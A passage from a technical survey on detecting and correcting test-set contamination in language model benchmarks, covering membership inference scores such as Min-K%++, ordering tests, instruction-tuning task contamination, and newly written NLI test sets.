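where each probability is the one the model gives to a token after reading the tokens before it. A loss below some threshold counts as a sign of membership.

Simple, common sentences also have a low loss, whether or not the model has seen them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several corrections for this. A researcher can subtract a second model's loss, divide the loss by the text's compressed size, or compare the loss with that on slightly altered copies of the text.

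Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely. Their Min-K% score looks only at those words. It averages the log probabilities of the *k* per cent of tokens that are least likely:

Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

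A score closer to zero suggests membership. Shi and colleagues settled on *k* = 20 after a small trial.

The example below uses the HANS-like sentence "The senators were helped by the managers near the actor". Its probabilities are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | The | senators | were | helped | by | the | managers | near | the | actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
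| Made-up probability | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| Natural logarithm | −1.61 | −6.91 | −2.30 | −5.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −6.21 | −5.30 | −0.51 | −5.81 |

The loss over all ten words is 3.53. Min-K% uses only the two least likely words, "senators" and "managers", which gives (−6.91 − 6.21) / 2 = −6.56. If training on the sentence made these two words ten times as likely, the two least likely words would be "actor" and either "helped" or "near", and the score would rise to −5.55.

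A Min-K% score that depends on two words is fragile, and many HANS sentences are so short that the score would depend on even fewer. For the HANS hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", Min-K% would use a single word. Shi and colleagues found that shorter texts are harder to classify, and even the shortest texts they tested were more than twice as long as an average HANS pair.

The wording of HANS is also a problem. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data, and HANS has a small, mostly everyday vocabulary. A model that had trained on HANS would also learn to expect words like "senator" and "manager", which would raise the scores of other sentences from the same templates, including ones it had never seen.

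Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjust the score of each token for the alternatives:

token score = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest *k* per cent of these token scores. Suppose the next word in a text has a probability of 0.2. If eight other words have a probability of 0.1 each, this word is the most probable and scores +2. If a single other word has a probability of 0.8, it scores −2. Loss and Min-K% give the word the same value in both cases.

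All of these scores apply to one item at a time. Loss and Min-K% need the probability of each token in a user-supplied text. Some commercial services have provided these probabilities, and Shi and colleagues ran Min-K% on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so in practice it is limited to models with public weights.

### Accuracy on planted items

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

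The Hubble models allow a fair test of membership inference because their developers randomly chose which test items to plant in the training data and how often. In their 2026 paper on correcting contaminated scores, Wei and colleagues tried to detect planted items in the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens.

| Planted set | Test | AUROC, 1 copy | AUROC, 16 copies | AUROC, 64 or 256 copies |
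|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Loss | 0.534 | 0.689 | 0.995 |
| WinoGrande | Min-K% | 0.522 | 0.661 | 0.982 |
| WinoGrande | Min-K%++ | 0.534 | 0.684 | 0.987 |
| WinoGrande | Comparison with the clean twin model | 0.555 | 0.731 | 0.995 |
| MMLU | Min-K%++ | 0.563 | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| PopQA | Min-K%++ | 0.551 | 0.724 | 0.995 |

Min-K%++ is little better than guessing when the pretraining data contains only one copy of an item. A better formula would probably not help much, since even a comparison with the clean twin, which outsiders never have for a real model, gives only 0.555. Failing to detect a single copy matters little for scores, because one copy hardly changed them in this model.

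Sixteen copies are more worrying. When 30 per cent of the MMLU items in a test had 16 copies, the model's score was about 6 points too high, which implies a gain of about 20 points on the planted items. Min-K%++ still ranked a planted item below an unplanted one about a fifth of the time. On PopQA, the implied gain was almost 40 points, and Min-K%++ got the order wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

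Shi and colleagues got better results by continuing to train LLaMA 7B on 27 million tokens that included test items. Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.98 on IMDb and 0.91 on BoolQ, two of the datasets used to build the contrast sets. With a learning rate ten times lower, AUROC fell to 0.76 and 0.64. The results at both learning rates are close to a best case for detection, since the continued training included very little other text that could make the model forget the test items.

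### Differences in date and topic

Researchers often do not know which texts a released model was trained on, so they need another way to find members and non-members. Shi and colleagues used the dates of Wikipedia pages to build the WikiMIA benchmark, in which the members are pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A model may assign lower probability to the newer pages simply because they contain unfamiliar names and events.

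Duan and colleagues avoided this by using the Pile, a public training collection with its own held-out test split. They tested the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile, and found that membership tests barely beat guessing. On the Pile as a whole, loss had an AUROC of 0.513 for the 12-billion-parameter model, and the best test reached 0.558. Membership was clearly easier to detect only in computer code. They attribute the weak results to large training sets that a model reads about once, and to the overlap between members and non-members. About a third of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia texts also occurred in the training data.

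Zhang and colleagues applied Min-K%++ to the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, a benchmark made by Duan and colleagues. The method's AUROC was 0.703 on WikiMIA's shortest texts but 0.580 on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR, even though MIMIR's excerpts are longer and should have been easier to classify.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that simple classifiers that never query a model separate members from non-members in existing benchmarks better than published membership tests do. This holds even on some benchmarks designed to remove differences between the two groups. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) similarly concludes that Min-K% was separating texts by time period. On random subsets of the Pile, where dates did not distinguish members from non-members, its AUROC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. Newer methods such as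 *Gap-K%* (2026) are still evaluated on WikiMIA, where a high score is weak evidence that a method would detect a leaked challenge set.

Comparing ANLI with new items about the news of 2026 would have the same problem. One safeguard is to repeat the test on a control model that cannot have seen either group, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does for models trained on tables. Only accuracy beyond what the test achieves on the control counts as evidence of membership. GPT-2 could serve as the control for challenge sets, since its training text predates all four sets.

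HANS allows an even better control, because its templates can produce any number of new sentences with the same vocabulary and structure. The second HANS file is unsuitable because it is also public. A researcher could compare average scores for the new and published sentences instead of classifying single items. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when it pools many documents.

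A rough calculation suggests that pooling scores across items could make a weak signal detectable. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.534 means the average member scores 0.12 standard deviations above the average non-member. With 1,000 independent items in each group, that difference is 2.7 standard errors, and with 30,000 in each, it is nearly 15. HANS is large enough for this comparison, although its short sentences may give a weaker signal per item than WinoGrande's. The test would detect copies of the file, but it could miss exposure to near-duplicates because that would raise the scores of both groups.

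### The order of a test set

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order in which a test set's items appear in the published file. A model that has trained on the file may find that order more likely than a shuffled one. The test has five steps:

1. Split the file into groups of consecutive items.
2. Join the items of each group in their published order, and compute the log probability of the whole text.
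3. Shuffle the items within the group many times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled texts.
4. Subtract: *sᵢ* = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average *sᵢ* across the groups is above zero.

This requires the log probability of long texts, as loss does. It judges a whole set and cannot identify the items that leaked.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The test missed all three sets planted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For 1,000 MNLI items planted ten times, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In further runs, the test detected some sets with as few as two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the detection threshold at about four.

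This threshold is useful for robustness claims because, for models trained on little text, the ordering test starts to work at about the number of copies where large gains begin. Their model trained on about 14 tokens per parameter. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, a model of similar size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after four copies it recalled about a third of the answers it would otherwise have missed. A negative result would make a large gain from intact copies of the file less likely, but it would be weak evidence about reordered copies or near-duplicates.

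The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that their published order carries no information. Challenge sets can easily fail this condition. If a file lists HANS items subcase by subcase, even a model that has never seen HANS can predict a sentence more easily after several of the same form. If ANLI items about one passage are next to each other, the second copy of the passage is easy to predict from the first. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by shuffling HANS items only within a subcase and moving all the ANLI items on a passage together.

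Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, ran the ordering test on seven multilingual sets and seven models. It flagged PAWS-X, a translated version of PAWS, in six models, the NLI set XNLI in all seven, and 45 of the 49 set-model combinations overall. Such a high rate is suspicious because Ahuja and colleagues report no check for exchangeability and no control model. Oren and colleagues, who used a control model trained only on biomedical papers, found little evidence of contamination when they tested public models on eight English benchmarks.

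An earlier, smaller test did not flag XNLI in three older models. This is slight evidence against file order being the whole explanation, but a smaller test is also more likely to miss a real effect. Even if the PAWS-X result is correct, it concerns translations of the Wikipedia part of PAWS, whereas code-davinci-002's lead was on the Quora part. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show the extent of contamination. A tiny p-value is good evidence that a model has seen a file, but the tipping points depend on how many answers the model can recall.

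### Completion prompts and masked words

Other tests need only a model's output, so they also work on closed models. Oren and colleagues describe two kinds of completion prompt. In one, researchers ask a model to write out examples from a named test set. In the other, they give it the beginning of an item and have GPT-4 judge how closely the continuation matches the original. An exact, unpredictable match is persuasive evidence that the model saw that item in training, but these prompts work only when a model has strongly memorised the text, and they have no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

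In a masked-word test, a researcher hides one word of an item and asks the model to restore it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this with Qwen3.8-27B. At first, the hidden word could also appear in the other sentence of the pair, so the model could copy it. They then hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also computed average Min-K%++ scores for Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B.

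| Set | Hidden word restored, copying possible | Hidden word restored, copying ruled out | Min-K%++, OLMo 3 32B | Min-K%++, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 56.3% | 29.0% | −1.88 | −1.89 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 67.5% | 34.0% | −1.07 | −1.79 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 69.2% | 31.3% | −1.03 | −1.84 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 59.2% | 26.6% | −1.49 | −2.18 |

Ruling out copying halved the success rate on all four sets. The rate did not change on single-sentence tasks, which have no second sentence to copy from. The remaining successes do not prove memorisation either, since a good model can guess many words from their context. A comparison with newly written items would show how many words can be guessed this way, but the masked-word experiment did not include one.

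OLMo's scores for the first two ANLI rounds are the highest of any set that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. They attribute this to OLMo's familiarity with the passages in these rounds, which come from Wikipedia. The lower score for round 3, which has passages from other sources, fits this explanation. So do the *n*-gram counts, which show matches for many passages but few hypotheses. Qwen's scores show no such pattern, although it has probably trained on Wikipedia too. This may be because Qwen's later training as a chat model changed its token probabilities, whereas the OLMo model was a base version without that training.

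Most of the tokens in an ANLI item belong to the passage. If the passage has 50 tokens and the hypothesis ten, Min-K%++ with *k* = 20 uses the 12 lowest token scores, which could all come from the passage. A better test would give the model the passage as context but score only the hypothesis tokens, and compare those scores with scores for new hypotheses about the same passage. Without that comparison, neither the high scores for rounds 1 and 2 nor the lower score for round 3 shows whether contamination inflated Qwen's or OLMo's accuracy on ANLI.

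None of these studies ran Min-K%++ or the masked-word test on HANS, the original PAWS or contrast sets. The masked-word test would often be impossible on the first two. In the HANS item that pairs "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers", every content word appears in both sentences, so a model could copy any masked content word from the other sentence. The same is true of PAWS pairs made by swapping words. Completion prompts have a related weakness, because a model given the first sentence of such a pair already has all the words of the second.

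Contrast sets suit the masked-word test better. A researcher could hide the edited words in a film review and check whether the model fills in the edited or the original wording. A model that has memorised only the original IMDb review should fill in the original wording. Probability scores may also distinguish the original review from the edited one, because Duan and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of a member's tokens often made existing tests confidently classify the changed text as a non-member.

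### Correcting a contaminated score

Detecting leaked items does not show what a model would have scored without them. Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant some test items in the training data at known rates and use them to correct the model's score. The planted items show which Min-K%++ scores are typical of training data, so a developer can convert any other item's score into a probability that it leaked.

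Let *cᵢ* be the probability that item *i* leaked, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. The weighting estimator counts an item less the more likely it is to have leaked:

weighted accuracy = Σ (1 − *cᵢ*) *yᵢ* / Σ (1 − *cᵢ*)

The combined estimator keeps suspicious items, but partly replaces the model's result with *rᵢ*, the estimated probability that it would have got the item right without the leak:

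combined accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ [*cᵢ* *rᵢ* + (1 − *cᵢ*) *yᵢ*]

To estimate *rᵢ*, Wei and colleagues mainly used the confidence of another language model in the correct answer. A made-up test with four items shows the difference:

| Item | Result *y* | Probability of leak *c* | Expected result without leak *r* | Contribution to combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
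| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The uncorrected accuracy is 75 per cent. Weighting lowers it to 55 per cent (1.1 / 2.0), and the combined estimator lowers it to 44 per cent (1.77 / 4). The combined figure is lower because the items that probably leaked, A and D, are also difficult.

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on simulated test sets of 500 items, 30 per cent of which had leaked. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, measured against the score of the clean twin model. The combined estimator uses Qwen3 8B as the second model.

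| Set and method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, only difficult items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| WinoGrande, no correction | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| WinoGrande, weighting | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| WinoGrande, combined | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 9.9 |

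When leaks are random and heavy, the combined estimator removes most of the error. It does much worse when only difficult items have leaked. Suppose that 150 of 500 items are hard, and that the model would get 10 per cent of them right and 80 per cent of the rest. Its true score is 59 per cent. If all the hard items leak and the model memorises them, the score rises to 86 per cent. A perfect detector could remove all 150, but the model would still score 80 per cent on the easier items that remain.

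The combined estimator could recover the true 59 per cent, but only with good estimates of how the model would have scored on the leaked items had they not leaked. Wei and colleagues found that their estimates were less reliable for difficult items, where a leak also inflates the score most. Challenge sets may often have both problems, as with the HANS items where the shortcut fails.

Correction can also make the error larger. When only easy MMLU items had leaked, the uncorrected score was off by 0.5 points and the combined estimate by 11.2. When difficult items had leaked in a multiple-choice version of WinoGrande, weighting raised the error from 1.7 points to 4.7. A developer therefore needs some idea of which items leaked before choosing a method.

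Membership inference is less reliable without planted items. Singh and colleagues' method picks the detection threshold with the most striking estimated gain. Wei and colleagues adapted it to use Min-K%++ scores, and their version often marked about 60 per cent of items as contaminated when the true share was 30 per cent. With heavy random leaks, it cut the error on MMLU to 2.1 points but raised the error on HellaSwag from 5.8 to 8.0.

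Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the leak probabilities, although estimating the results without a leak took several hundred. Developers could also plant Wikipedia passages instead of test items. With the simpler Min-K% score, weighting calibrated on such passages reduced the MMLU error from 13.1 to 5.5 points when leaks were heavy, but doubled it from 1.8 to 3.6 with single copies. Planting has to happen during training, so it is too late to do it for code-davinci-002.

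A robustness gap also combines the errors of two scores. If each corrected score has an independent error of about 1.8 points, the gap has an error of about 2.5 points. That is larger than code-davinci-002's 2.3-point gap between MNLI and HANS, but much smaller than its 34-point lead over RoBERTa on PAWS.

The simulations cover only exact copies, but HANS can also leak through its templates. To measure that effect, a developer could choose some of the 118 templates at random, add new labeled sentences made from them to the training data, and keep the other templates out. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would estimate how much a model gains from exposure to a template, although the templates used in training would no longer be a fair test of that model's robustness.

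## Instruction tuning and dataset release dates

A model can be trained for a challenge set without seeing any of its test items. ANLI and PAWS also have labelled training items, which come from the same process as the test items. Some developers include these in instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Researchers may then prompt the tuned model and call the result zero-shot or few-shot, even though the model has already trained on labelled examples of the task. Li and Flanigan (2024) call this problem task contamination.

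If a model trained on ANLI's training items but not its test items, the methods in the previous sections would not detect the exposure. A search for the test hypotheses would find nothing, and membership inference would correctly classify the test items as absent from the training data. The tipping points don't apply either, because the model isn't recalling answers. It has in effect been fine-tuned on the challenge set's own distribution, as BERT was when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like items to its training data.

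### What the collections contain

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They grouped their 62 datasets by type of task, with ANLI in the NLI group and PAWS in the paraphrase group. To test FLAN on either dataset, they used a version trained without either group, because they considered the two tasks too similar.

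Later collections used different rules for choosing training tasks. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained the T0 models on part of P3, a public pool of prompts for existing datasets. They held out NLI but trained on PAWS. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks and trained Tk-Instruct on some of them, excluding any that shared a source dataset with a test task. *Pre-Training to Learn in Context* (2023) lists all three rounds of ANLI among those test tasks.

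Google's next collection, Flan 2022, merged the 2021 datasets with P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) states that Flan 2022 contains all three rounds of ANLI and labels its ANLI scores "Held-In".

| Models | ANLI | Other relevant training data |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021), version tested on NLI | Held out | IMDb and BoolQ, but not PAWS |
| T0, T0+ and T0++ | Held out | PAWS (Wikipedia part), AdversarialQA, IMDb |
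| Tk-Instruct | Held out | 757 English tasks, none from a dataset used in testing |
| Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM (2022) | Trained on | PAWS, BoolQ and most of the older collections |

A zero-shot ANLI score therefore means something different for FLAN than for Flan-T5. OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of OPT, may have the same problem as Flan-T5, because Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94 per cent of the tasks in its collection are also in Flan 2022.

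HANS is not among T0's datasets or the NLI datasets on which Wei, Bosma and colleagues report results. However, the FLAN collection includes MNLI. Comparing a prompted model tuned on the full collection with RoBERTa on HANS may be fair, but it does not test prompting against fine-tuning, because both models have been fine-tuned on MNLI. The same applies to the IMDb contrast set if the prompted model has trained on IMDb reviews.

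### How much training on the task adds

The three T0 models start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their instruction-tuning data. T0+ adds the datasets OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, including HellaSwag. T0++ also adds most of SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that includes WiC, in which a model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The figures are accuracies averaged over several prompts.

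| Test | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 33.6 | 86.1 (trained on it) | 86.1 (trained on it) |
| WiC | 56.6 | 55.0 | 70.0 (trained on it) |
| ANLI, average of three rounds | 41.2 | 41.3 | 44.4 |

HellaSwag accuracy rose by more than 50 points when its training items were added to the mixture, while accuracy on ANLI, which was not added, did not change. Webson and colleagues grey out results on datasets used in training in their table because those results are not zero-shot.

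Longpre and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction when they removed the FLAN 2021 datasets from an equally weighted training mixture. The average score on eight tests whose training items were in the full collection, including three ANLI rounds, fell from 64.9 to 55.3. On MMLU, which was never in the collection, the score fell only from 47.3 to 45.7. Some ANLI items probably remained in the mixture through Super-NaturalInstructions, so the full effect of training on these tests could be larger.

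FLAN and T0 provide some of the cleanest ANLI results for prompted models. Both teams held out NLI from fine-tuning, and nearly all the overlap they found between ANLI and their pretraining data was in ANLI's passages. T0 is slightly less clean because it trained on the paraphrase sets that FLAN's developers left out. Averaged over the three rounds, FLAN scored 46.2 without examples in the prompt and T0 scored 41.2. A supervised BERT-Large model scored 49.7. FLAN beat it only in round 3, by 47.0 to 43.5.

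Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured far higher scores for GPT-4o (71.4) and Qwen3.8-27B (75.2). Both models are much newer and could simply be better at inference. But a developer who used something like Flan 2022 would have trained on ANLI, and the ANLI scores alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, a FLAN model tuned without PAWS scored 61.5 without examples in the prompt and 66.2 with them. A supervised T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 91.9. Training on PAWS may therefore add about 26 points, although FLAN and T5 also differ in other ways. Si and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on the Quora part, where it scored 73.7. This is closer to FLAN's result than to T5's, which suggests that code-davinci-002 wasn't thoroughly trained on PAWS. But the comparison is rough because the test sets differ, and the model could still have seen a small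 number of PAWS training items.

### Older and newer datasets

When developers don't publish their training data, release dates can give some indirect evidence of contamination. Li and Flanigan tested twelve models, including five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. Nine of the datasets came out by 2019 and seven between 2021 and 2023. None is a challenge set discussed here, though four of the older ones (RTE, WNLI, QNLI and CB) test NLI or something close to it.

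For each model, they separated the datasets that came out before its training data were collected from those that came out afterwards. They then checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Their tables of scores yield these counts, with ties treated as failures:

| Prompt | Beat the baseline, dataset older than training data | Beat the baseline, dataset newer |
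|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 pairs (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Both differences are significant at the 99 per cent level. Li and Flanigan then set aside five of the newer pairs because the model could write examples of the task on request, which they took as a sign of contamination. In the remaining 51 pairs, only text-davinci-001 beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, on a dataset about sentiment in political news.

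They also looked for more direct evidence by searching the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna for task examples and checking the matches by hand. This was feasible because both models are versions of Meta's LLaMA with small, public fine-tuning datasets. In Vicuna's data they found 33 examples of RTE-style entailment and 28 of QNLI. Vicuna's accuracy was 10.6 points higher than LLaMA's on RTE and 10.0 points higher on QNLI. In Alpaca's data they found eight examples of sentiment classification, and Alpaca's accuracy on SST-2 was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's.

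A few dozen examples may therefore be enough to help, but accuracy also rose on tasks for which the search found no examples. Alpaca gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset about false assumptions in questions, and Vicuna gained 10.3 on StrategyQA. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than task examples, such as learning to answer in the requested form.

Li and Flanigan also asked each model to write training examples for a named or described task. The original GPT-3 could not do this for any of the 16 datasets. Text-davinci-001 could for three, text-davinci-002 for seven, and text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13. They see this as strong evidence of task contamination because zero-shot accuracy rose along with these counts. However, they did not require the output to match a real training item, and their prompts often described the inputs and labels. A model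 that can recognize entailment and follow instructions could therefore invent an acceptable example. The method also missed the sentiment examples known to be in Alpaca's data.

In their last test, Li and Flanigan had models write SQL queries for questions from the Spider dataset without seeing the table names, and counted only exact matches to the dataset's answers. The number of exact matches correlated strongly with accuracy when the models could see the names (the text gives 0.88 as R, a figure caption as R²). This is better evidence, although some names are guessable. For example, the table for a question about how many singers there are is called "singer". Li and Flanigan leave open how much of the accuracy came from contamination.

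### Are newer datasets harder?

The comparison by date assumes that the older and newer datasets are about equally difficult. To check this, Li and Flanigan removed some tasks known to be hard for language models and measured the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the rest. Accuracy did not correlate with release year (R² = 0.001).

That check covers difficulty after fine-tuning, which can differ from difficulty under prompting. Four datasets supply 44 of the 56 newer pairs. Their tasks are to judge whether a statement in a will is legally valid, whether a question rests on a false assumption, whether a sentence from the US central bank is "hawkish" or "dovish", and whether a headline is metaphorical. A fine-tuned model can learn how the annotators made these judgements from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to infer it from a short description. The false-assumption dataset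 also has a majority baseline of 72.8 per cent, the highest of all 16 datasets.

Low zero-shot scores can also have little to do with a model's ability to do the task. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3 per cent on SST-2 without examples and 91.7 per cent with them. Since SST-2 has only two labels, a score near zero almost certainly means the model did not answer with either label.

Comparing models on only the three datasets from 2021 holds dataset difficulty fixed. These datasets are newer than the training data of four models and older than that of the other eight. In the few-shot tests, the four models beat the baseline in 2 of 12 model-dataset pairs, and the other eight did so in 16 of 24. Model quality might still explain this difference, because the eight models include the three best in the GPT-3 series.

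Li and Flanigan also report that accuracy rose on the older datasets between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 but fell on the newer ones. They argue that OpenAI's instruction tuning must have been specific to certain older datasets. Their scores support this only for zero-shot prompts, where average accuracy on the seven newer datasets fell from 46.0 to 40.8. With few-shot prompts, it rose from 47.9 to 53.4. Si and colleagues' robustness results all come from few-shot prompts.

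The study shows that task contamination is likely for some combinations of model and dataset, but does not measure how large it is. Its newest models date from March 2023, so its finding that models rarely beat the baseline on clean tasks should not be applied to the models of 2026. A repeat with current models would need a stricter measure than a majority baseline, since they would probably beat that on most datasets, old or new. It would also need pairs of old and new datasets with the same task and labels, which newly written versions of a challenge set come close to providing.

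### What a comparison needs to disclose

"Prompted" usually means only that the researchers running the test did not change the model's weights. To describe how the model learned the task, they also need to report which labelled datasets the developer had already used to train it. These include any labelled data mixed into the last part of pretraining, because models retain what they learn late in training best.

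The name of an instruction-tuning collection does not show which of its datasets a model was trained on. P3 contains prompts for ANLI, for example, but T0 was not trained on them. A useful disclosure lists the datasets and splits used and specifies whether the developer held out only the test dataset or every dataset for the same task. If a model was trained on MNLI and SNLI but not ANLI, only the test dataset was held out. A useful disclosure also covers data generated by other models. Alpaca was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003 and Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT, and Vicuna's entailment examples came from those conversations rather than from an NLI dataset added on purpose.

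Researchers can check some of this when the training data are public. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data for duplicates of other tests, and a similar search could look for the training items of ANLI and PAWS. It also helps to report the base model's score, before instruction tuning, next to the finished model's. If only the finished model does well on ANLI, the later training is the cause, but it may have helped by improving instruction-following rather than by including NLI examples.

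For closed models, even a dataset's release date is not a reliable way to rule out contamination. The central-bank dataset came out in 2023, after the stated cut-off for every GPT-3 model, yet text-davinci-002 scored 61.5 per cent on it against a baseline of 49.4. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those inputs. This is speculation, but a private test set may stop being private once someone sends it to a commercial model.

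Outsiders can also compare successive versions of a closed model. T0+ improved greatly on HellaSwag but not at all on ANLI, and a similar isolated jump on one challenge set would be a reason to suspect that that set's training items had been added to the training mixture. A broad improvement across related sets would be easier to explain by better general ability. Neither pattern would be conclusive, and without disclosure, a closed model's score on ANLI or PAWS can show how well the product performs but not whether prompting made it robust.

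## Newly written test sets

A fresh test set contains items that people or programs wrote after the tested models' training data was collected. The models can't recall the answers, so researchers can check whether a model's accuracy drops between a public challenge set and a fresh counterpart. A drop alone doesn't show contamination, because the new items may be harder. The drop for a fine-tuned model whose pretraining data predates the public set can show how much harder they are.

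### Comparing two drops

The calculation has two steps:

drop = accuracy on the public set − accuracy on the fresh set

excess drop = prompted model's drop − fine-tuned model's drop

The scores in this example are invented.

| | Public set | Fresh set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| Lead of the prompted model | 16 | 11 | 5 |

The fine-tuned model had seen neither set, so its drop suggests that the new items are about 3 points harder. The other 5 points of the prompted model's drop are the estimated effect of exposure. The prompted model's lead shrinks by the same 5 points, and recall cannot explain the 11 points that remain.

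A claim about the robustness gap needs a fresh in-distribution set as well, since exposure may have raised both of the prompted model's scores.

The subtraction is valid only if harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much better than the other. Suppose a fresh two-label set reduces every model's accuracy above chance (50 per cent) by a fifth. A prompted model then falls from 80 to 74 per cent and a fine-tuned one from 60 to 58, so the prompted model drops 4 points more even without contamination. A fine-tuned baseline with a similar score on the public set is safer, as are several baselines that show how the drop varies with accuracy.

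A baseline that scores near chance has little room to fall on a new test set. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.6 on MNLI but only 52.4 on HANS, so its overall HANS score would barely fall however hard the new items were. RoBERTa, which scores 77.1 on HANS in the comparison by Si and colleagues, would be a much better baseline.

### How many items it takes

For one model, the number of items needed in each set is roughly

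*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy and *d* the drop to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop. At 75 per cent accuracy, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,200 items per set. An excess drop combines four scores instead of two, so it takes about 2,400 if the models' errors are independent. They usually aren't, since both models answer the same items and tend to miss the same hard ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 1,200 items are enough again.

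Fresh sets of the same size as the public ones could often detect only large effects:

| Fresh set the size of | Items | Detectable drop, one model | Detectable excess drop, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ contrast set | 339 | 9 points | 13 points |
| PAWS-QQP | 677 | 7 points | 9 points |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 5 points | 7 points |

Code-davinci-002 led RoBERTa by 8.9 points on the BoolQ contrast set, and a test with 339 new items could easily miss an exposure effect of that size. Code-davinci-002 led by 34 points on PAWS, where about 60 pairs in each set would be enough to check whether recall accounts for the whole lead.

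### New NLI items from September 2026

No published study seems to have made this comparison on HANS, ANLI, PAWS or contrast sets. The closest is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight prompted models on 368 new NLI items in November 2026. They took premises from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages created after 1 September 2026, and dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive words with OLMo 2's pretraining data.

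Two language models outside the tested group, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote a hypothesis for each label. The prompts for MNLI-style items included MNLI's original instructions and examples from its training set. The prompts for cue-free items ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as negation words in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the items for which every volunteer label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. That left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items and 52 pairs of sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

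The main experiment deleted all the nouns from each item. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

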